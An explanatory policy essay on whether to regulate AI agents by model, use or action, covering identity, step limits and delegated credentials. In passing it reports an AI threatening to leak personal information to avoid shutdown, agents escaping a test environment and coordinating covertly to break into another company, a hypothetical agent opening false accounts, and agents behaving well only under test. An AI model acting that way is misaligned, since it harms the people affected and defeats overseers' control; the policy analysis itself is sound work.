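# Regulating the actions of AI agents instead of models or uses

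## Regulating models, uses or actions

AI agent regulation covers software that can act on someone's behalf with little supervision. The field is young, and most of its vocabulary comes from an older debate over whether laws should target the people who build AI models or the people who use them. A model rule imposes a legal duty on those who develop or release an AI model, whatever anyone later uses it for. A use rule imposes a legal duty that depends on the purpose or setting in which a person applies AI, such as hiring or policing. Agents have prompted a third proposal, the action rule, which attaches a legal limit or duty to what an agent does, such as making a payment, signing a contract or entering a computer system.

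### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives nearly the same definition. The OECD's description, repeated by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), adds that agents use tools and adapt as circumstances change. A chatbot produces text for a person to act on, while an agent takes the action itself. This matters to lawyers because agents move AI "from content into conduct", in Baker McKenzie's phrase, and the law of contract, tort and computer access applies to conduct.

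A firm that makes garden furniture might give a purchasing agent one standing instruction, to keep the workshop supplied with screws, varnish and packing material at the best price within a monthly budget. The agent compares suppliers, logs in to their websites, places orders and pays, and nobody at the firm approves the individual purchases. The company that trained the underlying model is the developer. The furniture firm is the deployer, because it put the agent to work, and also the principal, because the agent acts on its behalf. Different parties would hold these two roles if, say, a software company ran the agent as a service for the firm. The suppliers, their websites and the bank are counterparties.

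In an experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop for about a month, choosing stock, setting prices and managing inventory. The shop lost money, and Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. These trials used models from 2025, and agents have become far more capable since. But the feature that matters for the law remains. A person sets the goal and the software picks the steps, so nobody at Anthropic decided to sell the cubes at a loss.

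### The case for regulating uses

The best-known advocate of use rules in the United States is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, which invests in AI startups and so has a financial interest in how AI is regulated. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the firm, Perault (2025) starts with how the law has treated older technologies. No single law governs how people build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is held responsible. Legislators regulated browsers and websites but not the basic internet protocols they are built on. If someone hurts another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker rather than regulating how hammers are made.

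In *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation*, Diallo (2023), a researcher on technology and human rights rather than an investor, also argues for regulating uses, but on consumer protection grounds. An algorithm that recommends investments raises different problems from one that recommends social media posts, and the United States already has a securities regulator for the first and a consumer regulator for the second. Diallo cites lending as an example of this approach working. In 2023 the federal consumer finance agency applied a decades-old equal credit law to lenders that use algorithms, requiring them not to discriminate and to explain refusals in detail. Diallo's argument explicitly depends on treating AI as a tool.

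Four commitments run through these writings, and they make a fair test for any rival approach, action rules included.

One is the freedom to build models. Perault objects that duties on developers favour large companies, which, unlike startups, can assign dozens of lawyers to compliance. However, a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* accepts a national transparency standard under which developers of the more powerful base models would disclose each model's builder, release date, intended uses, languages and licence terms, and the period its training data covers. So the objection is to permits and heavy procedures, and it is compatible with a light duty on developers.

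The advocates also want the law to focus on real harm. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* compares regulating development to a bank shot, in which the player hits the target indirectly, off the cushion. If the aim is to prevent fraud, prosecuting fraudsters is more direct than making every toolmaker write an assessment of how someone might use the tool to commit fraud.

The hammer analogy implies that the law should be neutral between technologies. Existing law on fraud, civil rights and unfair trading contains no exception for AI, so conduct that breaks it is illegal whether or not AI is involved. In the podcast discussion *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a16z staff add a practical reason for neutrality: the definition of "AI" keeps shifting, and a rule tied to today's development methods will soon be out of date.

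The remaining issue is enforceability. Here the case for regulating use is strongest as a criticism of badly drawn model rules and weakest in showing that rules on use can themselves be enforced. The podcast's speakers call rules on development easy to evade. Yet a16z's liability guide concedes that rules on harmful use become "paper tigers" unless agencies have the staff, money and technical skill to bring cases. It adds that gaps in enforcement will tempt legislators back towards regulating development, because an inspector can verify compliance paperwork more easily than a prosecutor can prove harmful conduct. This concession matters because there are millions of users but only a handful of frontier developers, and a regulator knows where the developers are.

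### Ball's three levels, and the objection from breadth

In May 2024 Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposed a finer division in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (Ball, 2024). In model-level regulation, the state oversees and approves frontier models. In use-level regulation, it writes rules for AI in particular settings, such as classrooms, police departments and insurance. Ball favours conduct-level regulation, which is technology-neutral. It relies on existing laws, such as those against murder, theft and fraud, and legislators amend them only where they are too burdensome or fail to anticipate a crime that AI makes possible.

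Ball took his example from that day's news. OpenAI had just demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could converse by voice. In the demonstration, a researcher pointed a phone camera at his own face and asked the model to guess his emotional state. The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Any user could ask GPT-4o to infer emotions, which raised the question of whether ChatGPT was unlawful in European schools. That question would not arise under conduct-level law. Ball argued that there is no obvious reason to forbid software from reading a colleague's face, since a person may lawfully do so.

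The example shows how a use rule can cover a general-purpose product that nobody designed for the forbidden use, but it is less convincing as an argument that the use is harmless. A manager reads a few faces in a meeting, while software can read every face in the building all day and store the results. Scale can give a legislature reason to single out an otherwise innocent act. The same applies to agents, which also do ordinary things in very large numbers.

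Ball was answering Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Hammond had written that regulating by use or risk sounds friendlier to markets but often reaches much further than regulating the technology itself, and had cited the AI Act as proof. Mowshowitz went further, arguing that a government that polices uses must check everyone's use of everything, which naturally ends in paperwork and surveillance across much of life, whereas a laboratory can deal with a rule on the technology once and leave everyone else free. Ball called this a serious misunderstanding because it conflated use with conduct. A reply underneath the essay, evidently Hammond's, accepted the distinction but denied that it settled anything. Hammond's original point was the AI Act's breadth, and preferring laws on conduct does not answer the separate case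 for using computing power to pick out a few laboratories for oversight. Hammond has the stronger argument here, because Ball had shown that there is a better alternative to use rules but not that model rules are unnecessary.

A year later, Ball accepted much of the objection. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that use rules can be more onerous than model rules. They cite a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required developers, distributors and users other than small businesses to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services or jobs. The bill defined "decision" so loosely that an employer who advertised a job on social media would plausibly have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the ad.

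Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to regulating models. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and, after an amendment, at a cost above $100 million. In the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question. It also released o1-mini, a small version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies that build frontier AI, instead of models or uses. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) raises another problem with regulating models, which is especially acute for agents. Certifying a model before release would mean foreseeing every tool it might use and every context in which it might operate, including tools that do not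 yet exist.

### When nobody chose the harmful step

In the hammer analogy, a person swings the hammer. Use rules and conduct-level law both work by finding that person, which is easy with an ordinary tool because whoever chose the use also chose the harm. With an AI agent, a person can choose the use while the software selects the harmful act. Suppose the furniture firm's agent finds that a supplier gives new customers 20 per cent off, and opens a series of accounts under invented company names to claim the discount on every order. The firm is using AI to buy screws and varnish, which is an innocuous use. The manager asked for the best price, and only the software selected the step that wrongs the supplier.

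Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment with the same structure and higher stakes. Anthropic gave Claude access to internal emails in a simulated firm and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. Claude learned from the emails that the managers planned to shut it down, reasoned that it could not pursue the goal while offline, and threatened to reveal personal information unless the managers cancelled the shutdown. The setting was artificial, and the experiment did not measure how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary business. But no classification of uses would have flagged the assignment, because nothing was wrong with it.

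The AI Act faces this problem when it classifies systems. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and outside certain regulated products, a system counts as high-risk when its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an adaptable, general-purpose agent has no settled context of use to classify beforehand. Draft guidelines that the European Commission issued in May 2026 partly close this gap. A general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, so a provider could not avoid the duties with only a disclaimer in the terms of service. The guidelines do not address harmful actions that an agent takes within its intended use.

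The liability proposal from a16z makes the same assumption. It would presume that users, not developers, are liable for "prompted outputs". A user could rebut the presumption where responsibility clearly lies with the developer, as when the developer deliberately designed a product to do wrong. This is sensible for a chatbot that writes a defamatory letter on request. But the purchasing agent was prompted for the "best price" and created a set of false accounts, which neither the firm nor the developer intended. The presumption would still make the firm liable, but it would lose its appeal, which was that it held people liable for what they chose to do.

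Anton Leicht generalises the point in *AI Is Not A Product*. Under the existing scheme, as Leicht describes it, individuals are to blame for harm they cause by misusing a product, and the developer is to blame if the product does harm when used as advertised. Leicht argues that autonomy weakens both rules, and expects rogue agents, agents that serve many users at once, and agents with instructions so vague that they are no longer anyone's direct proxy. This diagnosis fits the false accounts well. However, Leicht would regulate the inputs, meaning the companies that build AI and the control of data, computing power and models, instead of adopting action rules or otherwise trying to govern AI by its effects. Leicht accepts that some scams and other preventable harms would get through. Anyone who uses the diagnosis to support action rules should address whether rules about what agents do will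 become as tangled as rules about what AI is for.

Ball had made a more conservative reply by July 2024. People have hired others to act for them for centuries, and the people they hired have often done something unexpected. In Ball's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, the user of an agent is responsible for its actions, including crimes, unless the agent wildly exceeds the scope of its "employment". A court would determine that scope from the user agreement, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight may be liable for a bad booking, but not for a kidnapping that the agent arranges to extort a ticket. Ball thinks "it depends" is a good enough answer for the cases in between.

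Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code already bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including those about causation and foreseeability. People harmed by an agent may therefore still be able to get compensation from someone. But offences that require intent become hard to prove when no human formed that intent. The threat of punishment is also less effective at preventing a step that no person considered, because it deters only by influencing people's decisions.

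### Conduct law and action rules

Rules on what agents may do differ from Ball's conduct-level regulation, which relies on general law that applies to people whatever tools they use. Executive Order 14409, which the US president signed on 2 June 2026, is an example of the latter. Section 4 of the White House text directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing criminal statutes against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, expressly including people who use agents to obtain data unlawfully for criminal ends. The offender under these statutes is a human being or a company. Section 3 disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing of new models, so the order also preserves the freedom to build them.

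An action rule places a limit or a duty on something an agent does, whether or not anyone meant harm. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require AI-powered web crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose when they access websites, MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026) reported in July. A crawler that hid its identity would breach the rule even if it stole nothing. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a fiduciary duty on agents to act in the interest of the person they serve, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). In September, after OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler brought forward a bill on agent security, according to Sabin's *Lawmakers unveil new bill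 to secure AI agents* (2026). The bill seeks national standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks, IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported.

A court cannot fine software, so a rule on agents' actions must still place the duty on the deployer, the developer, or a bank or website through which the action passes. Under such a rule, the authority no longer has to prove what anyone intended, only that the agent acted outside the limit.

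| Kind of law | What brings it into play | Who must comply | Effect on the furniture firm's purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rule | Training or releasing a model | The developer | Tests before release; nothing about particular purchases |
| Use rule | The purpose or setting of the use | Mainly the deployer, sometimes the provider | Probably none, since buying supplies is not a sensitive use |
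| General law on conduct | A forbidden act, by any means | Any person | The firm may answer for deceiving a supplier, with proof of intent where the offence requires it |
| Action rule | An act by an agent | Whoever runs the agent, or a service the act passes through | The agent must identify itself, stay within limits and leave a record |

Action rules clearly fail one of the four commitments, neutrality between technologies, because a human buyer at the same firm need not carry a digital identity or log every click. Their defenders can reply that the law often attaches special duties to an activity because of how people carry it out. The *Fortune* article draws the comparison with driving and medicine, which the state regulates as activities. Mowshowitz's worry also applies, because a government that checks every action of every agent has built a good deal of surveillance in the name of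 avoiding burdens on developers.

Five kinds of action rule have emerged, and all of them would apply to a single purchase by the furniture firm's agent. When the agent arrives at a supplier's website, an identity rule would require it to show that it is an agent and whom it acts for. An entry rule would determine whether it may log in when the firm has consented but the supplier may not have. A rule on agreements would determine whether its order binds the firm, and a spending rule would cap what it can pay without human approval. A record rule would require a log of what it did and on whose authority. A reader's comment under Ball's July 2024 essay had already proposed part of this list, suggesting that agents be identifiable, record the scope of their authority and keep traces of their activity, and that counterparties check identity and authority before dealing with them. The commenter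 thought that the technology was nearly trivial and that it would be harder to stop people from running powerful agents outside such a scheme.

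## Choosing which agents and actions the rules cover

Each of these five rules needs a trigger, the fact that brings it into force. A drafter can base it on the kind of software, its degree of autonomy, the type of act, the size of the consequence, or the number of steps the software takes without a person. The table applies each trigger to three things the furniture firm's agent might do, and to the break-in at Hugging Face, which hundreds of OpenAI's agents carried out together. The thresholds are illustrative.

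| Trigger | Order for $80 of varnish | False accounts to claim discounts | One mistaken payment of $200,000 | Break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of software: any AI agent | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Autonomy: no person approves the act | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Type of act: opening accounts, breaking into systems | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
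| Consequence: more than $10,000 per act | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered only if someone can price the damage |
| Steps: more than 100 in a row by one agent | Not covered | Covered only after many accounts | Not covered | Covers only the agents that individually pass 100 |

The first two triggers cover everything, including the varnish. The other three are selective, and each misses something a legislature would probably want to cover.

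### Defining an agent

The EU's AI Act does not define an agent, and the draft technical standards that accompany it do not use the word as a legal category. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes this as deliberate, because legislators wanted a definition of AI that would survive changes in how engineers build it. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates "with varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Agents meet every part of this definition, and the words about autonomy cover both agents that ask for approval before each action and agents that never do.

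So the Act covers agents, but it also covers a great deal of software that only makes predictions or recommendations, and a system takes on no extra duties for being an agent. The heaviest duties still depend on intended use. In June 2026 EU lawmakers postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. In early 2026 the Commission's help desk for the Act was still describing its thinking on agents as preliminary, according to Nannini and colleagues.

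In the United States, the June 2026 discussion draft of the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "custodial user agent" as a software-based agent that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform, in a way that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. Neither AI nor autonomy appears in this definition, so a simple script might qualify. The platform must have had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in some month of the past year. A one-page summary, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), describes agents much more broadly, as systems that perceive their environment, act autonomously or by preset rules, and make decisions with minimal human oversight. That is close to the common definition quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*,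 but the legal text contains only the narrow version.

The draft's definition would cover the furniture firm's agent when it ordered screws through a giant online marketplace, but not when it ordered varnish from a small manufacturer's own website. If the firm ran the agent itself, it would count as a provider and would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before using the marketplace's interface for agents. Warner introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and so appear to the platform as the user. An agent that logs in to suppliers' websites may well work this way.

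Because the definition is based on authorisation, it covers only agents that have permission, which excludes the agents that broke into Hugging Face. This is reasonable in a bill whose main purpose is to give authorised agents a right of access to platforms, but copying the definition into a general law on agents would exempt the worst cases.

### Levels of autonomy

One could instead rank agents by how little a person controls them. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes five levels, from agents with narrow tasks and close supervision to agents that decide and act with minimal human intervention. An agent's level depends on how broad its tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and what access it has to outside tools and environments.

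Interface argues that an agent's autonomy is a better basis for rules than its model's capability or its particular uses. Capability tests and measures of the computing power used in training don't show how much control the user keeps, and rules for particular uses fit general-purpose agents badly, as the AI Act shows. Setting lighter duties for lower levels of autonomy would also give developers a reason to build approval steps and stop buttons, since these features would place an agent in a lower level.

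The model for this is British law on self-driving vehicles, which moves responsibility away from the occupant once the car drives itself. But that law also requires the authorities to decide whether a car can drive itself, and to authorise it, before it goes on the road. Nobody does this for agents, as interface acknowledges, and measuring an agent's autonomy is still an open research problem. The brief is also inconsistent about level 3, the middle of the scale. In the summary, responsibility starts to shift towards developers at that level, while the main text leaves users in charge up to and including it.

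The purchasing agent shows why it is hard to assign agents a level of autonomy. Its narrow task suggests a low level, but it also decides for itself when and how to order and has unrestricted access to the web, which suggests a high one. The firm could also change the level within a minute by requiring approval for every payment. Autonomy therefore depends more on the deployment and its settings than on the product, so a regulator could not assign one level for everyone who uses the same software. Autonomy works better as a condition within another rule. For instance, a law could impose a certain duty on a payment unless a named person approved it. A bank or court can check for that approval without assigning the agent a level.

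### The type of act and the size of its consequence

Nannini and colleagues come close to an action rule in explaining the AI Act, which does not contain one. Most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls on outside tools, so the design does little to determine which laws apply. They argue that this depends on the domain an agent works in, the external actions it performs, and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk under the Act. An agent that reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payment is not, unless it also does something like assessing a person's creditworthiness. The mistaken payment of $200,000 would therefore not bring the agent under the Act's heaviest duties, however much it hurt the firm. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to first inventory all of an agent's external actions,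 data flows, connected systems and affected persons. That inventory would also help someone drafting a list of regulated acts.

At least one American bill already bases liability on a specific act. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. The definition of an agent matters less in such a law, because breaking into a computer is serious however an agent is defined. But such a law covers only the acts it lists. One that names hacking does nothing about false accounts until someone adds them, and agents will keep finding harmful combinations of acts that nobody thought to name.

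Rules can also cover actions by the size of their consequences, which avoids the need to list each action. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, did this in its definition of "critical harms". *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) recounts that these included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight. But the size of a harm is usually known only afterwards. A threshold can stop an action in advance only if the amount is known beforehand, as with a payment. Even then, an agent can stay under a $10,000 threshold by splitting $200,000 into 21 payments of about $9,500.

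### Osogami's limit on unsupervised steps

Split payments and false accounts are wrongs made up of innocent actions, such as opening an account, applying a discount code and paying. Because agents can do wrong through a series of such actions, Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, argues that the law should limit how long an agent may act on its own, however its developers built it. His scheme is cautious because he is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe rather than cheated suppliers.

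Osogami starts with the measure that regulators already use, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Osogami says this measure works tolerably for language models because they share one architecture and differ mainly in size and in the quantity of training data. The number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (fragments of text). For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is about 4 × 10^25. But the training figure leaves out the computation that an agent performs while it works on a task, the same gap that OpenAI's o1 models exposed in SB 1047.

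Counting the later computation, known as inference compute, seems the natural repair. Osogami gives four reasons why it fails:

- Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute, and the relation changes with the task, the model and the search method.
- Several parties can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing of each other. If one run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a forbidden shortcut, a thousand independent runs have a 63 per cent chance that at least one finds it, though no single run used any more computation.
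- It is unclear where a run begins and ends, since an agent can store results and another agent can retrieve them later.
- An agent that keeps learning can train itself to do in one step what once took a long search, so a dangerous plan may later cost almost nothing to compute.

He also considers comparing a new agent's outputs with those of an agent that has proved safe. But there are infinitely many possible inputs, and averaging over them would hide the rare input that leads to a catastrophic output.

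This leaves the actions, which are what affect the world. Research on safe AI usually judges an action together with the state of the world in which the agent takes it, because the same act can be harmless in one state and disastrous in another. Osogami accepts the principle but thinks it unworkable here, because nobody can observe the full state of an open-ended environment or knows which of its features would warn of a catastrophe. Designers do know an agent's possible actions when they build it, and the agent can observe which ones it takes. He therefore judges the sequence of actions alone and requires it to be safe from any starting state that would normally occur without the agent. In defense, he cites mathematical systems in which the effect of the starting state gradually fades, though he concedes that the real world is rarely like that.

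Osogami calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if it carries a low existential risk and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, agents may take up to T actions in a row without consulting a human. To take more, an agent must consult a human and continue under careful supervision. After a period of safe operation at the new limit, regulators can treat sequences of T actions as strongly acceptable and raise the limit again.

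An appendix gives a formal version. Suppose that an unknown function g gives every sequence z a risk score, that z is acceptable exactly when g(z) ≤ 0, and that the scores of two sequences never differ by more than the distance between them. If a known sequence scores −ε or lower, every sequence within distance ε of it scores 0 or lower and is therefore acceptable. In Osogami's example, ε is 1, distance is the difference in length, and all sequences of up to 1,000 actions score −1 or lower, so the agent may take 1,001 actions.

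The example is flawed because, if distance is only a difference in length, any two sequences of 1,000 actions are at distance zero, and the assumption forces them to have exactly the same risk. A thousand web searches would be as dangerous as a thousand bank transfers. Osogami mentions subtler measures of distance but prefers length because regulators could apply it widely. He presents the mathematics as a design principle that cannot guarantee safety in practice. His informal argument is stronger. If T − 1 actions always leave the world in a safe state, and no single permitted action can cause a catastrophe from a safe state, then the Tth action cannot cause one either. The argument then depends entirely on the evidence for the first condition.

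### The number of possible sequences

Suppose the purchasing agent has 20 permitted actions, such as searching, logging in, opening an account, placing an order and paying. A tester can approve each action separately with 20 tests, but there are 8,000 possible sequences of three actions and about 10 trillion sequences of ten. A tester who has approved every action therefore still knows very little about the sequences. This problem is the strongest part of Osogami's case.

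The same arithmetic makes Osogami's rule hard to satisfy. At a million sequences a second, checking every ten-step sequence would take about four months, and checking every twelve-step sequence about 130 years. For 1,000 steps, the number of sequences has 1,302 digits. Evidence about "all" sequences therefore has to come from a sample. If a million independent runs pass without a disaster, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the disaster rate is below about three in a million. That would be excellent assurance for an agent purchasing varnish, but nowhere near enough where the possible disaster is human extinction. The estimate also holds only if the agent behaves in use as it did in testing, and Osogami himself warns that agents may recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

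A developer or deployer would make three filings. The first describes the action space, which is the set of actions the agent may take on its own. The second states the autonomy limit, the longest sequence of actions allowed before a human must intervene, and explains how the filer counts length. The third gives evidence that shorter sequences are safe, including past performance and test results. An authority would review the filings and decide whether to allow deployment, with different limits for different types of agent. Osogami suggests that the agent could keep its own count and shut down at the limit, with legal penalties for developers and deployers who evade the rule.

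This is a licensing scheme. It leaves people free to train models, but nobody could deploy an agent without an official's approval, which is a heavier procedure than the disclosure duties a16z was willing to accept. Osogami says an agent is not yet fit for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each is safe. Read literally, this test would keep most existing coding agents off the market, because a coding agent can write and run almost any program, and "run this program" is a single action.

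### Testing the step limit

A limit on steps depends on what counts as a step. Osogami would ignore an agent's internal reasoning and count only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to outside software or dealings with people. This is sensible, but the filer decides what counts as one action. A developer could combine searching, ordering and paying into one tool called "buy supplies", which would turn three steps into one. If every three-step sequence were bundled this way, a limit of ten steps would permit thirty of the original actions. Osogami answers that filers must explain their count to the authority, and that they have an incentive to define actions in ways that let the agent do useful work. That incentive seems to make the problem worse, since larger steps make an agent more useful under the same limit. His own scheme offers a better reply, because it requires each permitted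 action to be safe on its own. If the authority insisted on this, a developer who turned 20 actions into all 8,000 possible three-step bundles would have to show that each bundle is safe.

The length of an action sequence is also a weak proxy for risk. One transfer to a fraudster does more damage than a thousand price comparisons. Osogami agrees that length does not measure risk directly, but replies that longer sequences let an agent achieve more, including more dangerous things. That does not show that an agent is more likely to do something dangerous, only that it could. Frequent interruptions are also a problem, because a manager who must approve an agent's work every ten steps will soon do so without reading it. If each click resets the count, the agent can then take 10,000 steps with almost no supervision. The law would have to specify what a person must review before the count resets.

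For several agents working together, Osogami replaces the sequence with an action graph, which shows all their actions and how one agent's results feed into another's. As with sequences, a graph of N actions is acceptable if all graphs of N − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. A central controller can count the actions of the agents it directs, and agents without a controller should report their actions to one another. When agents cooperate by chance, none of them can detect the joint graph whose actions need counting, and Osogami says he has no solution to this.

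The Hugging Face incident exposed a related gap in limits that apply to each agent separately. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them carried out the attack. The agents averaged roughly 58 messages and files each, so the average agent would have complied with a limit of 100, even though the group's total was more than 700 times that. Counting messages across the whole graph would have solved this in theory. But that count would depend on agents reporting their own cooperation, which is least reliable when they coordinate through a channel their operator has not approved, as these agents did.

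The last problem is timing, because agents already take thousands of steps on a single task. Osogami wrote that the law must prohibit sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions until there is evidence that they are safe. If regulators started with a limit of ten steps and added one a week, they would reach 1,000 after 19 years. He says he intends to slow the growth of autonomy, and regulators could choose larger increments. They could also accept the lengths at which agents already operate as proven safe, arguing that no catastrophe has followed. The limit would then restrict agents very little, and the evidence for it would include the summer when hundreds of agents broke into another company.

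The proposal is therefore more persuasive as a diagnosis than as a general limit. It shows that a rule must also cover the combined effect of an agent's acts, not just list which acts are permitted. Software could help by evaluating the whole path an agent has taken instead of counting steps. A legislature could more simply count particular acts for each principal instead of each agent. A rule that a firm's agents may open only one account with a supplier would catch the second false account, however many steps came before it and however many agents shared the work. Bundling steps would not help the firm, because the supplier counts accounts. But the supplier can apply the rule only if it can tell that two agents with different names are working for the same firm.

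## Identifying each agent and the person who answers for it

A supplier that allows each customer one account has to know which customer an agent is working for, and most other rules on agents' actions require the same information. A monthly spending cap on the furniture firm does little if five of its agents look like five separate buyers. A website cannot check a firm's consent without knowing which firm the agent represents, and an injured party cannot tell whom to sue from a log that records only "agent 4471 paid $900". Some crude limits work without this information. For example, a bank could refuse any single automated payment above $10,000. But an agent can split a larger payment into smaller ones, and detecting this requires knowing which payments were made for the same customer.

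Until recently, sellers learned who an agent's user was without having to ask. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that the agents of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's Operator, could buy nothing until the user entered a name and card details. An agent that trades for days without its user skips that step. Even if the user is responsible, the people who deal with the agent still have to find the user. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed a unique identifier that would link each action to an agent and to its user, deployer and developers. Later designs add proof of what the user allowed the agent to do.

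### How a delegated credential works

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that outsiders should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the specific actions it is trying to take. The paper compares this to the permission people already give a calendar app to read their appointments.

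A credential of this kind relies on digital signatures. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed a statement and that nobody has altered it since. For the furniture firm, the process might have five steps:

1. The firm proves its identity to an issuer, such as a bank or a commercial identity service. The issuer signs a certificate linking the firm's name to the firm's public key.
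2. The manager signs a statement with the firm's private key. It gives the agent's own public key, the acts the agent may perform (searching, opening one account per supplier, ordering and paying), a monthly limit of $2,000 and an expiry date.
3. The agent presents both documents to a supplier. The supplier replies with a random number, which the software around the agent signs with the agent's private key. This proves that the visitor holds the key and has not merely copied the documents.
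4. The supplier checks the signatures, the expiry date and whether the permissions cover this order. It also decides whether it trusts the issuer.
5. The firm can revoke the credential at any time by having it added to a list of cancelled credentials, which suppliers consult.

Many agents in use today have nothing like the third step. In August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in *Back to the Future* that people often give agents long-lived keys and "bearer tokens", which work for anyone who presents them. People also leave these credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs.

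Revoking an agent's credential may not stop it immediately. If suppliers download the list of cancelled credentials once an hour and the agent acts once a second, the agent can take up to 3,600 more actions after the firm cancels its authority. A credential that expires after five minutes reduces this to 300, even if no supplier consults the list, but the firm must then issue 288 credentials a day. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks whether the authority is still current each time someone relies on it. This nearly eliminates the delay, but every purchase then depends on a status service that must never go down.

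Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, list four conditions for relying on an agent's ID. The ID must arrive unaltered, its stated author must have written it, it must belong to the agent presenting it, and the recipient must trust the author. Cryptography can handle the first three. The fourth is harder, as the false accounts show, because an agent that can invent a company name can also generate a key for that company and validly sign a statement on its behalf. Only the issuer's check in step one prevents this. Even a careful issuer may certify one buyer under several names, because real shell companies are cheap to set up in many places.

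### Model, instance or firm

A drafter also has to decide what the credential identifies. Under the formal test in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an attribute is an identifier only if every agent has a value for it and no two agents share one. A model's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its files, fails this test because all agents running the same release have the same hash. The paper calls it a partial identifier. A supplier could still use the hash to turn away every agent running a release it learns is easy to hijack, but the hash would not show which of a million agents opened the false accounts.

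Chan and colleagues would instead identify the instance, which is roughly one user's chat session. Two instances of one model can behave very differently, because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker has taken one over. An instance's ID could also carry or link to other information, such as safety certifications, past incidents and the instance that created it. They compare this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to find that aircraft's maintenance history. However, an instance can be very short-lived. Under their definition, even asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new one. A supplier that counted accounts by instance would treat the firm as a new customer whenever it restarted its agent.

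The limit on accounts therefore needs an identifier for the principal that stays the same across all of the principal's agents. An investigator who wants to stop a particular agent needs an identifier for the instance, and someone recalling a faulty release needs one for the model. If the law can require only one of these, it should be the principal's, because the principal can be sued and made to hand over records that identify the instance and the model. If a software company runs the agent as a service, the credential should name that company too, because it can switch the agent off. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* lists agents that work for several users at once as a distinct use case, and these would need a separate credential for each user.

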